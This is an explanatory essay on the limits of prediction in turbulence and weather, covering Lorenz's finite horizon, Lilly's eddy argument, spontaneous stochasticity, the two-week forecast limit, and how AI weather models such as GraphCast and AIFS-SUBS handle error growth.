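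## Turbulence: a horizon that better measurement cannot extend

In a chaotic system without noise, such as the Lorenz equations, a smaller initial error always allows a longer forecast. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in some deterministic fluids, two states that differ by a small error become as different as two states picked at random within a certain time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". As Valadão, Aurell and colleagues point out in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), this contradicts the horizon formula, T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

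The formula assumes that errors of every size up to the tolerance grow at the same rate λ. In turbulence, small errors grow much faster than large ones, so each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast less than the previous improvement did.

### Eddies of many sizes

A turbulent fluid contains swirling motions, or eddies, of many sizes. Wind near the ground, for example, stirs up eddies as much as a kilometre across. These break up into smaller eddies, which break up in turn, until viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns the motion of the smallest ones into heat. The Reynolds number is the speed of the largest eddies times their size, divided by the viscosity. The higher it is, the wider the range of eddy sizes. It is about 230 million for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, according to *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales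 of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024).

In 1941 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued that the typical speed u of an intermediate eddy depends only on its size ℓ and on ε, the energy that each kilogram of fluid passes down to smaller eddies per second. On that assumption, u must be proportional to (εℓ)^(1/3), the only combination of the two with units of speed. An eddy turns over in about ℓ/u, which is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). The table applies these rules to the air near the ground, for which Bandak and colleagues put ε at 0.04 watts per kilogram.

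| Eddy size | Typical speed | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3.4 m/s | 4.9 minutes |
| 100 m | 1.6 m/s | 63 seconds |
| 10 m | 0.74 m/s | 14 seconds |
| 1 m | 0.34 m/s | 2.9 seconds |
| 10 cm | 0.16 m/s | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.5 mm (the smallest) | 0.03 m/s | 0.02 seconds |

Small eddies move more slowly than large ones, but they have so much less distance to cover that they turn over far sooner.

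### Lilly's argument

The meteorologist Douglas Lilly used these turnover times to estimate how long an error takes to reach the largest eddies. Suppose a forecaster knows the large eddies exactly but nothing about those below a certain size. The unknown eddies disturb slightly larger ones, and after roughly one turnover time the forecast of the larger ones is wrong too. The error then spreads to the next size up in the same way, and so on.

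Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the error has to climb through five sizes, each twice the last, the total is

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 2.4

turnover times of the largest eddy. With infinitely many sizes it is 1/(1 − 0.63), or only 2.7.

Near the ground, five eddy sizes, each half the one before, run from 1 km down to about 60 metres, and 2.4 turnover times of the largest eddy come to about 12 minutes. Knowing every smaller eddy as well would extend the forecast by less than 80 seconds. Under Lilly's argument, each further halving of the smallest known eddy adds 37 percent less time than the one before, whereas the horizon formula would have each halving add the same amount.

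The figure of 2.7 is rough, since it assumes that an error takes exactly one turnover time to reach eddies of twice the size. If the error reached eddies of four times the size in that time, the total would be 1.7. The exact total matters less than the fact that it is finite. Lilly and Lorenz reached this conclusion without using Lyapunov exponents, and their work had no connection to chaos theory, as Valadão and colleagues note.

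The argument requires small eddies to turn over faster than large ones. If an eddy's speed were proportional to its size, eddies of all sizes would turn over in the same time. Each halving would then add as much time as the last, and the horizon would again have no upper limit. Something close to this happens in certain two-dimensional flows. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, reports that models of the average statistics of turbulence suggest an intrinsic limit in three dimensions but not in two. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in two-dimensional flow without viscosity, interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable, the opposite of Lorenz's picture.

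Lorenz investigated his proposal with equations for the average error in eddies of each size. He derived them from the laws of two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for eddy speeds typical of three-dimensional flow. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* calls this mismatch the main objection to his model. Lilly's sum avoids the objection if the flow is three-dimensional, as it is in eddies up to about a kilometre across. Larger weather systems are much wider than they are deep, so the sum may not apply to them.

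### A growth rate for each size of error

Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, connected Lorenz's picture with chaos theory by letting the Lyapunov exponent depend on the size of the error. Their finite-size Lyapunov exponent is one of the replacements for the ordinary exponent that Boffetta and colleagues review. To measure it, start with an error of size δ, wait until it has grown by a fixed factor r, such as 2, and repeat this many times. If the average wait is τ(δ), then

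λ(δ) = ln r / τ(δ).

Aurell and colleagues originally averaged the inverse of the waiting time. Valadão and colleagues average the waiting time itself, which addresses Smith's objection that the inverse of an average rate is not an average time.

For very small errors, λ(δ) equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. In a system with a single timescale, it stays near that value until the error is almost as large as the attractor, then drops to zero. Turbulence has two regimes before that drop. Here the error δ is a difference in velocity. While it is much smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies, it grows at a constant rate. Those eddies set the rate because they turn over fastest. It is roughly the inverse of their turnover time, or about 50 per second near the ground.

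A larger error has already ruined the forecast of every eddy slower than δ and is now spoiling the forecast of eddies whose speed is about δ. By Kolmogorov's rule, these have a size of δ³/ε and turn over in a time of δ²/ε. The growth rate is roughly the inverse of that time:

λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ².

An error of 30 cm per second therefore grows at a hundredth of the rate of an error of 3 cm per second.

The horizon follows by adding up the time the error spends at each size. Growing from δ to δ + dδ takes a time of dδ/(δλ(δ)), so

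T = ∫ dδ/(δλ(δ)), from δ₀ to Δ.

If λ(δ) is constant, this gives the logarithmic formula. If λ(δ) = ε/δ², it gives

T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/(2ε).

With this second formula, an initial error of a tenth of the tolerance gives 99 percent of the longest possible horizon. Cutting the error to a hundredth of the tolerance raises that to 99.99 percent, whereas the same improvement would double the horizon under the logarithmic formula.

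In principle, a forecaster could gain time by making the initial error far smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies, where the logarithmic formula holds. But at a growth rate of 50 per second, extending the forecast by one second requires an initial error about 10²² times smaller, and extending it by one minute requires an error about 10¹³⁰⁰ times smaller. Lorenz's claim is therefore not strictly true of a fluid with viscosity, but no instrument could measure accurately enough to extend the forecast this way.

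Testing both regimes requires a very wide range of eddy sizes. To simulate every eddy in a cubic kilometre of air near the ground, a computer would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ grid points. Researchers therefore often use shell models, which represent all the eddies of one size by a single complex number. Each size is half the last, so about two dozen numbers cover the range from a kilometre to half a millimetre. Each number interacts with those for the closest sizes, a force drives the largest eddies, and viscosity damps the smallest. A shell model omits the eddies' positions and shapes, but it passes energy from large eddies to small ones much as a real fluid does.

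Valadão and colleagues ran a shell model at two viscosities, one a hundred times the other. Tiny errors grew faster when the viscosity was lower. For errors larger than the speed of the smallest eddies, the viscosity made no difference, and λ(δ) followed the 1/δ² law.

Real turbulence is intermittent, with quiet periods and violent bursts, so eddy speeds do not follow Kolmogorov's rule exactly. Aurell and colleagues showed that the 1/δ² law should still hold, because the growth rate depends on the average energy flow ε, which intermittency does not change. But intermittency narrows the range of errors to which the law applies, so that it starts at a larger error than Kolmogorov's theory predicts.

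### Molecular motion as a source of error

Even a forecaster who knew the velocity of the air everywhere would not know how its molecules were moving. Their random motion makes the velocity of every small parcel of air fluctuate slightly. The Soviet physicists Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz added this thermal noise to the equations of fluid flow. The noise is extremely weak, with about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times the energy of the smallest eddies in the figures that Bandak and colleagues use. The speed of the fluctuations is therefore about 6,000 times lower than that of the eddies, or roughly 0.005 millimetres per second.

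In the 1950s Robert Betchov suggested that instabilities could amplify thermal noise into new, unpredictable eddies (recounted in Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025, *Beyond chaos*). In 1979 the physicist David Ruelle estimated how fast this happens. Chaos in the smallest eddies amplifies the noise exponentially, so the noise reaches the eddies' own speed after ln 6,000, or 8.7, of their turnover times. Near the ground that takes about 0.17 seconds. The error then spreads from each eddy size to the next larger one, as in Lilly's argument.

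Valadão and colleagues add the two stages together. For eddies with turnover time τ, the error caused by thermal noise arrives after about

T ≈ τ + τη [ln(uη/uth) − 1],

where τη and uη are the turnover time and speed of the smallest eddies and uth is the thermal speed. For eddies of 1 km, τ is nearly five minutes and the other term is 0.15 seconds. Noise a million times weaker would delay the error by only another 0.27 seconds. In the doubling map, by contrast, reducing the noise a thousandfold extended the longest possible horizon from about 19 steps to 29.

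Bandak and colleagues tested this with a shell model that included thermal noise. They started many copies from exactly the same state but gave each different random noise. The starting state followed Kolmogorov's rule exactly in one set of runs and was a snapshot from a turbulent simulation in another. At first, the squared differences between copies grew in proportion to time, as they would from noise alone. They then grew exponentially, as Ruelle had predicted, and finally the differences spread steadily from small eddies to large ones.

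The researchers counted an eddy size as randomized when the variance between copies reached half its final value. With the Kolmogorov start, the time this took for eddies larger than about 10 cm was

t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3),

which is 3.4 turnover times. This gives 2 seconds for eddies of 10 cm, 10 seconds for 1 metre and 17 minutes for 1 km. The latest time at which they show the spread of the error is 194 seconds, so the figure for 1 km is an extrapolation.

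They also compared the possible velocities of one eddy size at a fixed time, for Reynolds numbers from 6 million to 100 million. As the Reynolds number rose, the direct effect of the noise weakened, but the copies continued to differ just as much. The distribution of velocities settled into a fixed shape, tens of thousands of times wider than the noise alone could make it. A different kind of noise gave the same shape. Without noise, each Reynolds number gave a single velocity, and these velocities did not converge as the Reynolds number rose.

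*Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) finds the same spread from small scales to large ones in a different model, a chain whose parts become smaller and faster towards its tip. It also explains why weaker noise makes so little difference as the Reynolds number rises. A higher Reynolds number adds smaller and faster eddies, which amplify the weaker noise more quickly.

### Spontaneous stochasticity and the order of the limits

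Spontaneous stochasticity is randomness that persists even as the noise that triggers it shrinks to zero. It occurs only if the viscosity also shrinks to zero, and fast enough compared with the noise.

A simple equation for two specks of dust in turbulent air shows how this is possible. Suppose that they are a distance r apart and move away from each other at the speed of an eddy of that size. In suitable units,

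dr/dt = r^(1/3).

If two specks start a distance r₀ apart, they reach a distance of 1 after a time of 1.5 × (1 − r₀^(2/3)). This time is 1.485 for r₀ = 0.001 and 1.49985 for r₀ = 0.000001. It is never more than 1.5, however close together the specks start.

If they start at exactly the same point, the equation does not determine when, or whether, they separate. They can separate at once, following r = (2t/3)^(3/2), stay together forever, with r = 0, or stay together for any length of time and then separate. The usual theorem that guarantees a single solution does not apply, because r^(1/3) has infinite slope at r = 0.

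Viscosity removes this ambiguity. It smooths the flow at scales below the smallest eddies, where the speed of separation becomes proportional to r, so specks that start together stay together. Thermal noise pushes them apart. If the noise vanishes first, at a fixed viscosity, the specks stay together, even when the viscosity then vanishes. If the viscosity vanishes first, even the weakest noise drives the specks far apart in a finite time, and their paths remain random when the noise vanishes too.

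Mathematicians have proved this for the Kraichnan model, which replaces the turbulent flow with a rapidly changing random one. The separating solution also matches the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson's 1926 finding, from balloon data, that the mean squared distance between objects drifting in turbulent air grows as the cube of time.

The same ambiguity can affect the flow as a whole. Mathematicians have proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can have many solutions from the same sufficiently rough starting state. This makes spontaneous stochasticity possible but does not prove that it happens.

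In *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025) show that the choice of limit matters in a model closer to a real fluid than a shell model is. The model keeps the form of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid, but includes only a sparse set of wavelengths, each about 1.6 times the next. When they weakened the noise at a fixed Reynolds number, the possible outcomes narrowed to a single value. But when they raised the Reynolds number, so that viscosity and noise decreased together, the outcomes stayed spread out. The spread was the same for noise settings that differed by a factor of 10,000.

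Another test started from a smooth state. Without viscosity, the rate at which parts of this flow spin becomes infinite at about time 0.11, and after that the equations may no longer have a single solution. As the Reynolds number rose, the noisy model's outcomes converged on a single value at time 0.075, before that point, but not at time 0.2, after it.

Real fluids always have some viscosity and noise. Bandak and colleagues estimate that the flow would become predictable again only if the noise were weaker than about e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number. For the air near the ground, this threshold is about 10^(−6,600), and thermal noise is far stronger. *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026) likewise stresses that weak physical noise is enough to cause substantial uncertainty at large but finite Reynolds numbers.

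Without noise, the shell model had only one future from each starting state, so the randomness comes from the molecules, just as the randomness of the doubling map comes from the choice of starting number. Valadão and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they conclude that at high Reynolds numbers nature is "fundamentally and spontaneously stochastic". If the molecules obey deterministic laws, Laplace's intelligence could still predict the wind, but only by following every molecule.

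The new result is that the strength and type of noise hardly affect the uncertainty about large eddies. This helps anyone who forecasts probabilities, because an ensemble does not need an accurate model of molecular motion. Almost any weak disturbance of the small eddies should produce the right range of outcomes for the large ones.

### What simulations of the full equations show

Simulations of the full Navier–Stokes equations confirm that errors spread from small eddies to large ones, according to Eyink and Goldenfeld. Valadão and colleagues cite simulations of three-dimensional turbulence that confirm the 1/δ² law. These results support a finite horizon when velocity errors are larger than the speed of the smallest eddies, as they are in any realistic forecast.

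Ruelle's estimate for tiny errors is less well supported. It implies that λ grows as the square root of the Reynolds number (Re^0.5). Shell models give a power of about 0.47, and intermittency can explain the difference. Recent simulations of three-dimensional turbulence give a different value, and researchers still disagree about why. One possible reason is that large eddies carry small ones along, which cannot happen in a shell model.

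There is less evidence that thermal noise can randomize the largest eddies. Simulations of the full equations with thermal noise reach Reynolds numbers of only about 500. These simulations, and others that follow individual gas molecules, show that the noise changes the motion at the smallest scales. One molecular simulation also found effects at large scales, but Bandak and colleagues point out that its Reynolds number was too low to show whether the outcomes settle into a fixed distribution. The claim for the atmosphere therefore rests on shell models. Ortiz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet looked for spontaneous stochasticity in the full three-dimensional equations.

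The evidence is better for some special flows. Eyink and Goldenfeld cite simulations with realistic fluid equations in which two layers slide past each other or a heavy fluid lies on top of a light one. The outcomes remained random as the disturbances became weaker. However, these simulations start with an infinitely thin boundary between the layers, which real fluids can only approximate.

Laboratory experiments can reach much higher Reynolds numbers, but they have not settled the matter because it is very hard to track enough particles that start close together for long enough. Mixing experiments provide indirect support. In strong turbulence, a dissolved substance mixes at a rate that does not depend on how fast its molecules diffuse. Eyink and Theodore Drivas have proved that, away from solid walls, this can happen only if the paths of particles are spontaneously random. This is good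 evidence about particles, but it does not show that the whole velocity field behaves the same way.

Forecasters do not need the answer, because other small disturbances in the air are usually much stronger than thermal noise and would limit forecasts of the large eddies even if thermal noise could not.

### The literal butterfly

Lorenz's best-known image is of a butterfly in Brazil whose wingbeat sets off a tornado in Texas. Palmer, Döring and Seregin review the historical evidence in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) and conclude that Lorenz was referring to the finite forecast horizon described in his 1969 paper. People now usually use "butterfly effect" to mean sensitive dependence in simple chaotic systems.

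Viscosity might wipe out a disturbance as small as a butterfly's before it could have this effect. Valadão and colleagues tested this by following 1,000 disturbances to their shell model, each made only at a scale smaller than the smallest eddies. Typically, a disturbance shrank for about 8.5 turnover times of the smallest eddies and then grew exponentially. Disturbances at smaller scales shrank further, some by several orders of magnitude, and took much longer to recover. This initial shrinking is compatible with a positive Lyapunov exponent, which describes growth only after a disturbance has taken on the form that grows fastest.

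When the model included thermal noise, the disturbance shrank only to the thermal level. It then grew just like the difference between two copies that started in the same state but had different noise. A disturbance this weak can still change the later flow, but the motion of the molecules would have made the flow just as unpredictable without it.

The experiment better describes a disturbance smaller than a butterfly's wingbeat. Near the ground, the smallest eddies in the air are about half a millimetre across, while a butterfly's wings measure several centimetres. In air that is already turbulent, a wingbeat would therefore disturb eddies that viscosity hardly affects, and much of the disturbance could start spreading to larger eddies immediately.

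Even so, errors in the large-scale wind may matter more to a forecaster. A 1 percent error in a wind of 10 metres per second is 10 cm per second, the full speed of an eddy 2.5 cm across. Perfect knowledge of the smallest eddies would be little help to a forecaster with an error of that size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors, rather than errors from the smallest eddies alone, may often limit forecasts of weather systems between about 10 and 1,000 km across.

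## Weather: what the two-week limit is and whether it holds

The two-week limit on weather forecasts, often attributed to chaos, dates from the 1960s, when it was an estimate of how far ahead forecasters could predict with good measurements. Later it came to mean a limit that no measurements could extend. The evidence for these two claims differs.

### Where the two weeks came from

In 1966 the American meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues used early computer models of the global atmosphere to estimate how fast errors grow. Errors in one model doubled every five days, which suggested a limit of about two weeks, as Vonich and Hakim recount in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2026). By the horizon formula, this doubling time gives a two-week horizon if the initial error is about a seventh of the tolerance, because errors double 2.8 times in two weeks and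 so grow about sevenfold. Halving the initial error would add five days, so the estimate depended on the quality of the measurements and set no upper limit.

The upper limit came from Lorenz's 1969 argument that errors spread from small eddies to large ones in a finite time. For the largest weather patterns, that time was also about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim object that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive mid-latitude storms, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged. Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Predictability and Prediction*, call the two-week limit a hypothesis and compare it to Moore's law, the observed trend in computer chips. They consider it a reasonable extrapolation from 1960s models but not fundamental physics.

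In 1982 Lorenz instead measured error growth in real forecasts, using the daily forecasts up to ten days ahead that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had recently begun issuing. Today's one-day forecast and yesterday's two-day forecast both describe tomorrow's weather, and the small difference between them acts like an initial error. Lorenz followed such differences to longer lead times over 100 winter days and found that small ones doubled in about two and a half days, half the time Charney's group had reported. The actual forecast errors grew faster than these differences because the model was imperfect, and the gap between the two indicated how much a better model could improve the forecasts. Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

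That is roughly what happened. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that ECMWF's forecasts were useful for about ten days, up from seven thirty years earlier.

Meteorologists conventionally call a forecast "useful" while its anomaly correlation, r, exceeds 0.6. To calculate r, they map the forecast and observed heights at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, subtract the climatology from both maps, and correlate what remains. If the forecast varies as much as the real atmosphere, its mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times that of the climatology. This ratio is 0.8 at r = 0.6 and reaches 1 at r = 0.5, so a forecast at the threshold is only slightly better than the climatology.

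### How much perfect measurements would add

The practical limit of weather forecasts, with present data and models, is ten days. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead forecasts could reach with nearly perfect data and models. Nobody has nearly perfect data, so researchers estimate the intrinsic limit by treating a model as if it were the atmosphere. They run it several times from almost identical starting states and measure how long the runs stay similar.

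Zhang and colleagues did this with ECMWF's operational model, which had a 9-km grid. They ran ten-member ensembles for 20 days from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere, and in the other by a tenth as much. Shrinking the differences extended forecasts of mid-latitude weather by up to five days, which puts the intrinsic limit at about 15 days. They found much less room for improvement in forecasts of thunderstorms and other small features. To check whether the results depended on the model, they also did a single pair of runs with an American model on a 3-km grid.

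Forecasts for early January 2016 illustrate the loss of predictability at 15 days. Most of northern Europe was then more than 5 °C colder than normal, while temperatures in most of the United States were near normal. The 15-day forecast missed the European cold. One ensemble member that started from almost the same state as that forecast predicted mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

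If a tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by five days, the error doubles every 1.5 days. If errors of all sizes doubled at that rate, each further tenfold reduction would add another five days, and there would be no intrinsic limit. An experiment that tests only one reduction can't rule this out.

Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, tested how much further ahead forecasts could reach if the initial uncertainty were smaller. They used ICON, a German weather model, on a 40-km global grid. For each of 12 start dates spread over a year, they ran five 31-day forecasts with initial differences of 100, 50, 20, 10 and 0.1 percent of the current uncertainty. The largest possible gain was four to five days, and reducing the uncertainty to 10 percent of its current level would achieve nearly all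 of it. The further hundredfold reduction gave little extra benefit, though it would have added ten days if errors kept doubling every 1.5 days.

Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) traces the limit to errors that start in clouds and grow in three stages. Tiny errors first grow very fast in storm clouds, where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the forecast clouds bear no relation to the real ones. Waves in the air then carry the errors away from the clouds, and they settle into the larger circulation. Finally, the errors grow along with the large weather systems until they reach planetary size. Present forecasts begin with errors large enough to start at the third stage, so the fast growth in clouds makes little difference to them. That growth becomes the main limit only when the initial errors fall to about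 a tenth of their present size.

Forecasters have therefore yet to reach the two-week limit. *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts* (Craig and Selz, 2025) states that this is true of mid-latitude forecasts on average. Individual forecasts may come closer to the limit in some weather patterns than in others.

The exact figure is less certain than the existence of a limit, because the experiments measure the predictability of a model, which depends on how well the model represents clouds. *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) used a global model with a grid fine enough to represent large storm clouds directly. In this and similar work, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. These times exceed two weeks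 partly because errors keep growing for some time after a forecast stops being useful. Shen and colleagues also list longer horizons for particular phenomena, such as 22 days for Indian monsoon rainfall.

### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network developed by Google DeepMind to forecast the weather. Like the machine-learned forecasters of the Lorenz system, it advances the forecast in steps, each six hours long. It was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

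The usual way to start GraphCast on a past date is to give it the ERA5 state for that date. Vonich and Hakim looked for a better starting state in five steps:

1. Run a two-day forecast from the ERA5 state.
2. Compare it with what happened, according to ERA5, at every six-hour step.
3. Work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each starting number would affect the total error.
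4. Change all the starting numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
5. Lengthen the forecast by three days and start again from the improved state.

They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, with up to 14 days of later weather. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the start times they continued to 32 days, calculating with more digits because longer forecasts required finer adjustments. The anomaly correlation of these forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and statistically significant for 33 days. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in such states.

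No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because step 2 requires the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way of finding such starting states in real time. They claim that the starting states exist, and that the atmosphere is therefore probably predictable for at least a month at large scales.

The noisy doubling map shows why the second part does not follow from the first. With kicks of strength σ = 10⁻⁶, even a forecaster who knows the starting value exactly can see only about 19 steps ahead. But after the event, someone who knows all the kicks can add

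σ[ξ(0)/2 + ξ(1)/4 + ξ(2)/8 + …]

to the starting value. The exact rule, run without noise from this adjusted value, then stays within about 0.58σ of the noisy trajectory for as long as the record lasts. Each term in the sum makes up for a kick that has not yet happened. Because the map is so sensitive, an adjustment of less than a millionth is enough to reproduce every later accident.

Vonich and Hakim define the limit as the time beyond which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error. By that definition the noisy doubling map has no limit, although nobody can forecast its twentieth step. If disturbances from clouds act on large weather systems like random kicks, a starting state chosen in hindsight could compensate for them, as it can in the doubling map. The atmosphere is far more complicated than the doubling map, so this doesn't prove that such compensation explains Vonich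 and Hakim's result. But it does mean that finding a starting state that reproduces a month of weather is weak evidence that anyone could have forecast that month.

A better test is how long the forecasts stay good after the last day of weather used to adjust them. The forecasts adjusted with 14 days of weather kept some advantage over the ordinary ones until about day 30, or 16 days after the data ended. This is consistent with a two-week limit counted from the last observation. In the forecasts adjusted with 32 days of weather, the anomaly correlation was no longer statistically significant a day after the data ended.

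The adjustments could also exploit quirks of the network. Altering a single pixel, for example, can change an image classifier's output. Vonich and Hakim reply that such alterations are designed to increase a network's error, whereas their adjustments reduced it over dozens of successive states. They also found that the average adjustment makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5.

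To find out how much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast, they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model. At four days, the error fell by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, where some forecasts got worse. The comparison somewhat favors GraphCast, because Pangu-Weather has no input for vertical air motion and takes one starting state instead of two. Even so, much of the adjustment evidently compensates for GraphCast's own errors. An earlier study by the same researchers, of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not confirm this.

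The 21 percent result still suggests that the best available starting states contain errors that matter, and that correcting them would help more than one model. The average adjustment, which a forecaster could apply without hindsight, reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent. The experiment also shows that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for several weeks from a suitable starting state. In Smith's terms, it can shadow the observations, at least roughly, for much longer than its ordinary forecasts last.

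### The missing butterfly effect in AI models

If tiny errors grow too slowly in GraphCast, its long forecasts are weak evidence about the limit in the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig first raised this problem in 2023 with Pangu-Weather. According to LMU Munich, where the work was done, small initial errors grew very slowly in that model, so a user who trusted it would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

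In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models, including GraphCast. They reduced the initial differences to a thousandth of the current uncertainty and compared the results with runs of ICON, a physics-based model, including one run on a 2.5-km grid. In some AI models, the differences did not grow quickly at first, and there was no sign of an intrinsic limit. In others they grew quickly, but because of numerical noise, and in some models the growth depended on the type of computer chip. None of the AI models reproduced the way differences grow in storm clouds in ICON.

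All but one of the AI models in that test give a single forecast from each starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models designed to produce ensembles. In all four, the differences between ensemble members spread from smaller to larger scales. At wavelengths of about 400 km, the differences in three of the models were already as large as they could get at the start, so these models could not show fast growth. In the fourth, Google's NeuralGCM, the initial differences were less than a tenth as large, and they did not grow as expected. The paper's evidence on fast growth therefore comes from one model and one start date, though it agrees with the earlier tests.

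Vonich and Hakim suggest that the AI models may be right. If small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly, it is not a defect for a model to lack fast small-scale error growth, and the physics-based models exaggerate the effect of clouds.

The best evidence against this reading comes from *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026). They used another set of Lorenz's equations, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The fast variables are known to make errors in the slow ones grow quickly. An AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but lacked this fast error growth, with a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true value. When they trained the same network on all the variables at closely spaced times, the fast growth appeared, and forecasts of the slow variables became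 about seven times less accurate.

An AI model can therefore lack the butterfly effect even when the system it learned from has it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The network learns the average effect of these motions on the large scales, but not how they magnify errors. This helps explain why AI models forecast so well, and it means that slow error growth in GraphCast is not evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

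They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which exists in four versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its errors grew slowly. Errors grew much faster in the 1-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with Lorenz's equations, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds some error of its own.

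In another test, they trained AI models to run backwards and work out past weather from the present. A physics-based model cannot do this because friction and mixing smooth out differences over time, so running the equations backwards rapidly magnifies small errors. Yet an AI model trained on ERA5 gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past and 9.1 days into the future. The model has evidently learned a system that is smoother and more reversible than the real atmosphere.

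This hardly matters for current forecasts, because their initial errors are still large. It would matter to a weather service that used an AI model to decide whether to buy better instruments, because the model would overestimate how many days the instruments would add to the forecast. The best current estimate of the intrinsic limit for mid-latitude weather is still somewhat more than two weeks, and it comes from physics-based models that still simplify clouds.

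### Forecasts two to six weeks ahead

Weather services nevertheless issue subseasonal forecasts, which reach up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF announced on 4 December 2026 that the AI model AIFS-SUBS had begun producing them experimentally (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). The model advances the weather 24 hours at a time, while ECMWF's shorter-range AI model takes 6-hour steps. Taking three-quarters fewer steps gives errors fewer chances to build up.

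One of its first published forecasts, made on 29 November, was for Christmas week. It showed most of Europe about 1 °C warmer than normal, and ECMWF cautioned that this meant a shift in the odds. The forecast did not predict which days would be mild.

ECMWF explains that most information about the starting state is lost after about two weeks, while the influence of the ocean and land is still weak. Much of the remaining skill comes from a few large, slow patterns. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy tropical rain that travels eastwards over 30 to 60 days and affects weather far outside the tropics. Another is a sudden stratospheric warming, in which the air high above the pole warms sharply and the winds around the pole weaken, affecting surface weather for weeks. Seventeen days ahead, 45 members of the AIFS-SUBS ensemble predicted the warming of 10 November 2026.

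AIFS-SUBS does about as well overall as ECMWF's physics-based model in weeks 2 to 6, with smaller systematic errors. It predicts the rain-cloud part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation about eight days further ahead. In *Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Peings, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran two other AI models from 447 past dates and found similar results. Both matched the ECMWF model over the North Pacific from week 3 onwards, but all three had low skill in the mid-latitudes.

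In October 2026 a new method for forecasting two to six weeks ahead made headlines. In *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, Paul (2026) wrote for *Popular Science* that the method "challenges 50 years of chaos theory". Judah Cohen, a climate scientist who helped develop it, said in Winn's *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (2026) that he had never completely believed in the two-week limit, because the atmosphere keeps returning to certain patterns.

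*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) predicts the average temperature, average air pressure and total rainfall over a week, for days 19 to 25 and 26 to 32, rather than daily weather. For each place, it divides past values into five equally common ranges, from lowest to highest, and gives the probability that the week's value will fall in each.

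The method corrects the output of existing models. One part learns where and at what time of year a model's past probabilities were wrong. The other blends the model's forecast with recent observations and climatology. The final forecast is the average of the two. The method builds on *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022), which corrected single-value forecasts for the United States.

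Guan and colleagues use a score that is 0 for the climatology and 1 for a perfect forecast. ECMWF's physics-based model, after the corrections that weather services routinely make, scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature between 2016 and 2024. The new method raised this by 26 to 37 percent. It also doubled the score of AIFS-SUBS, which averaged 0.03 in 2025.

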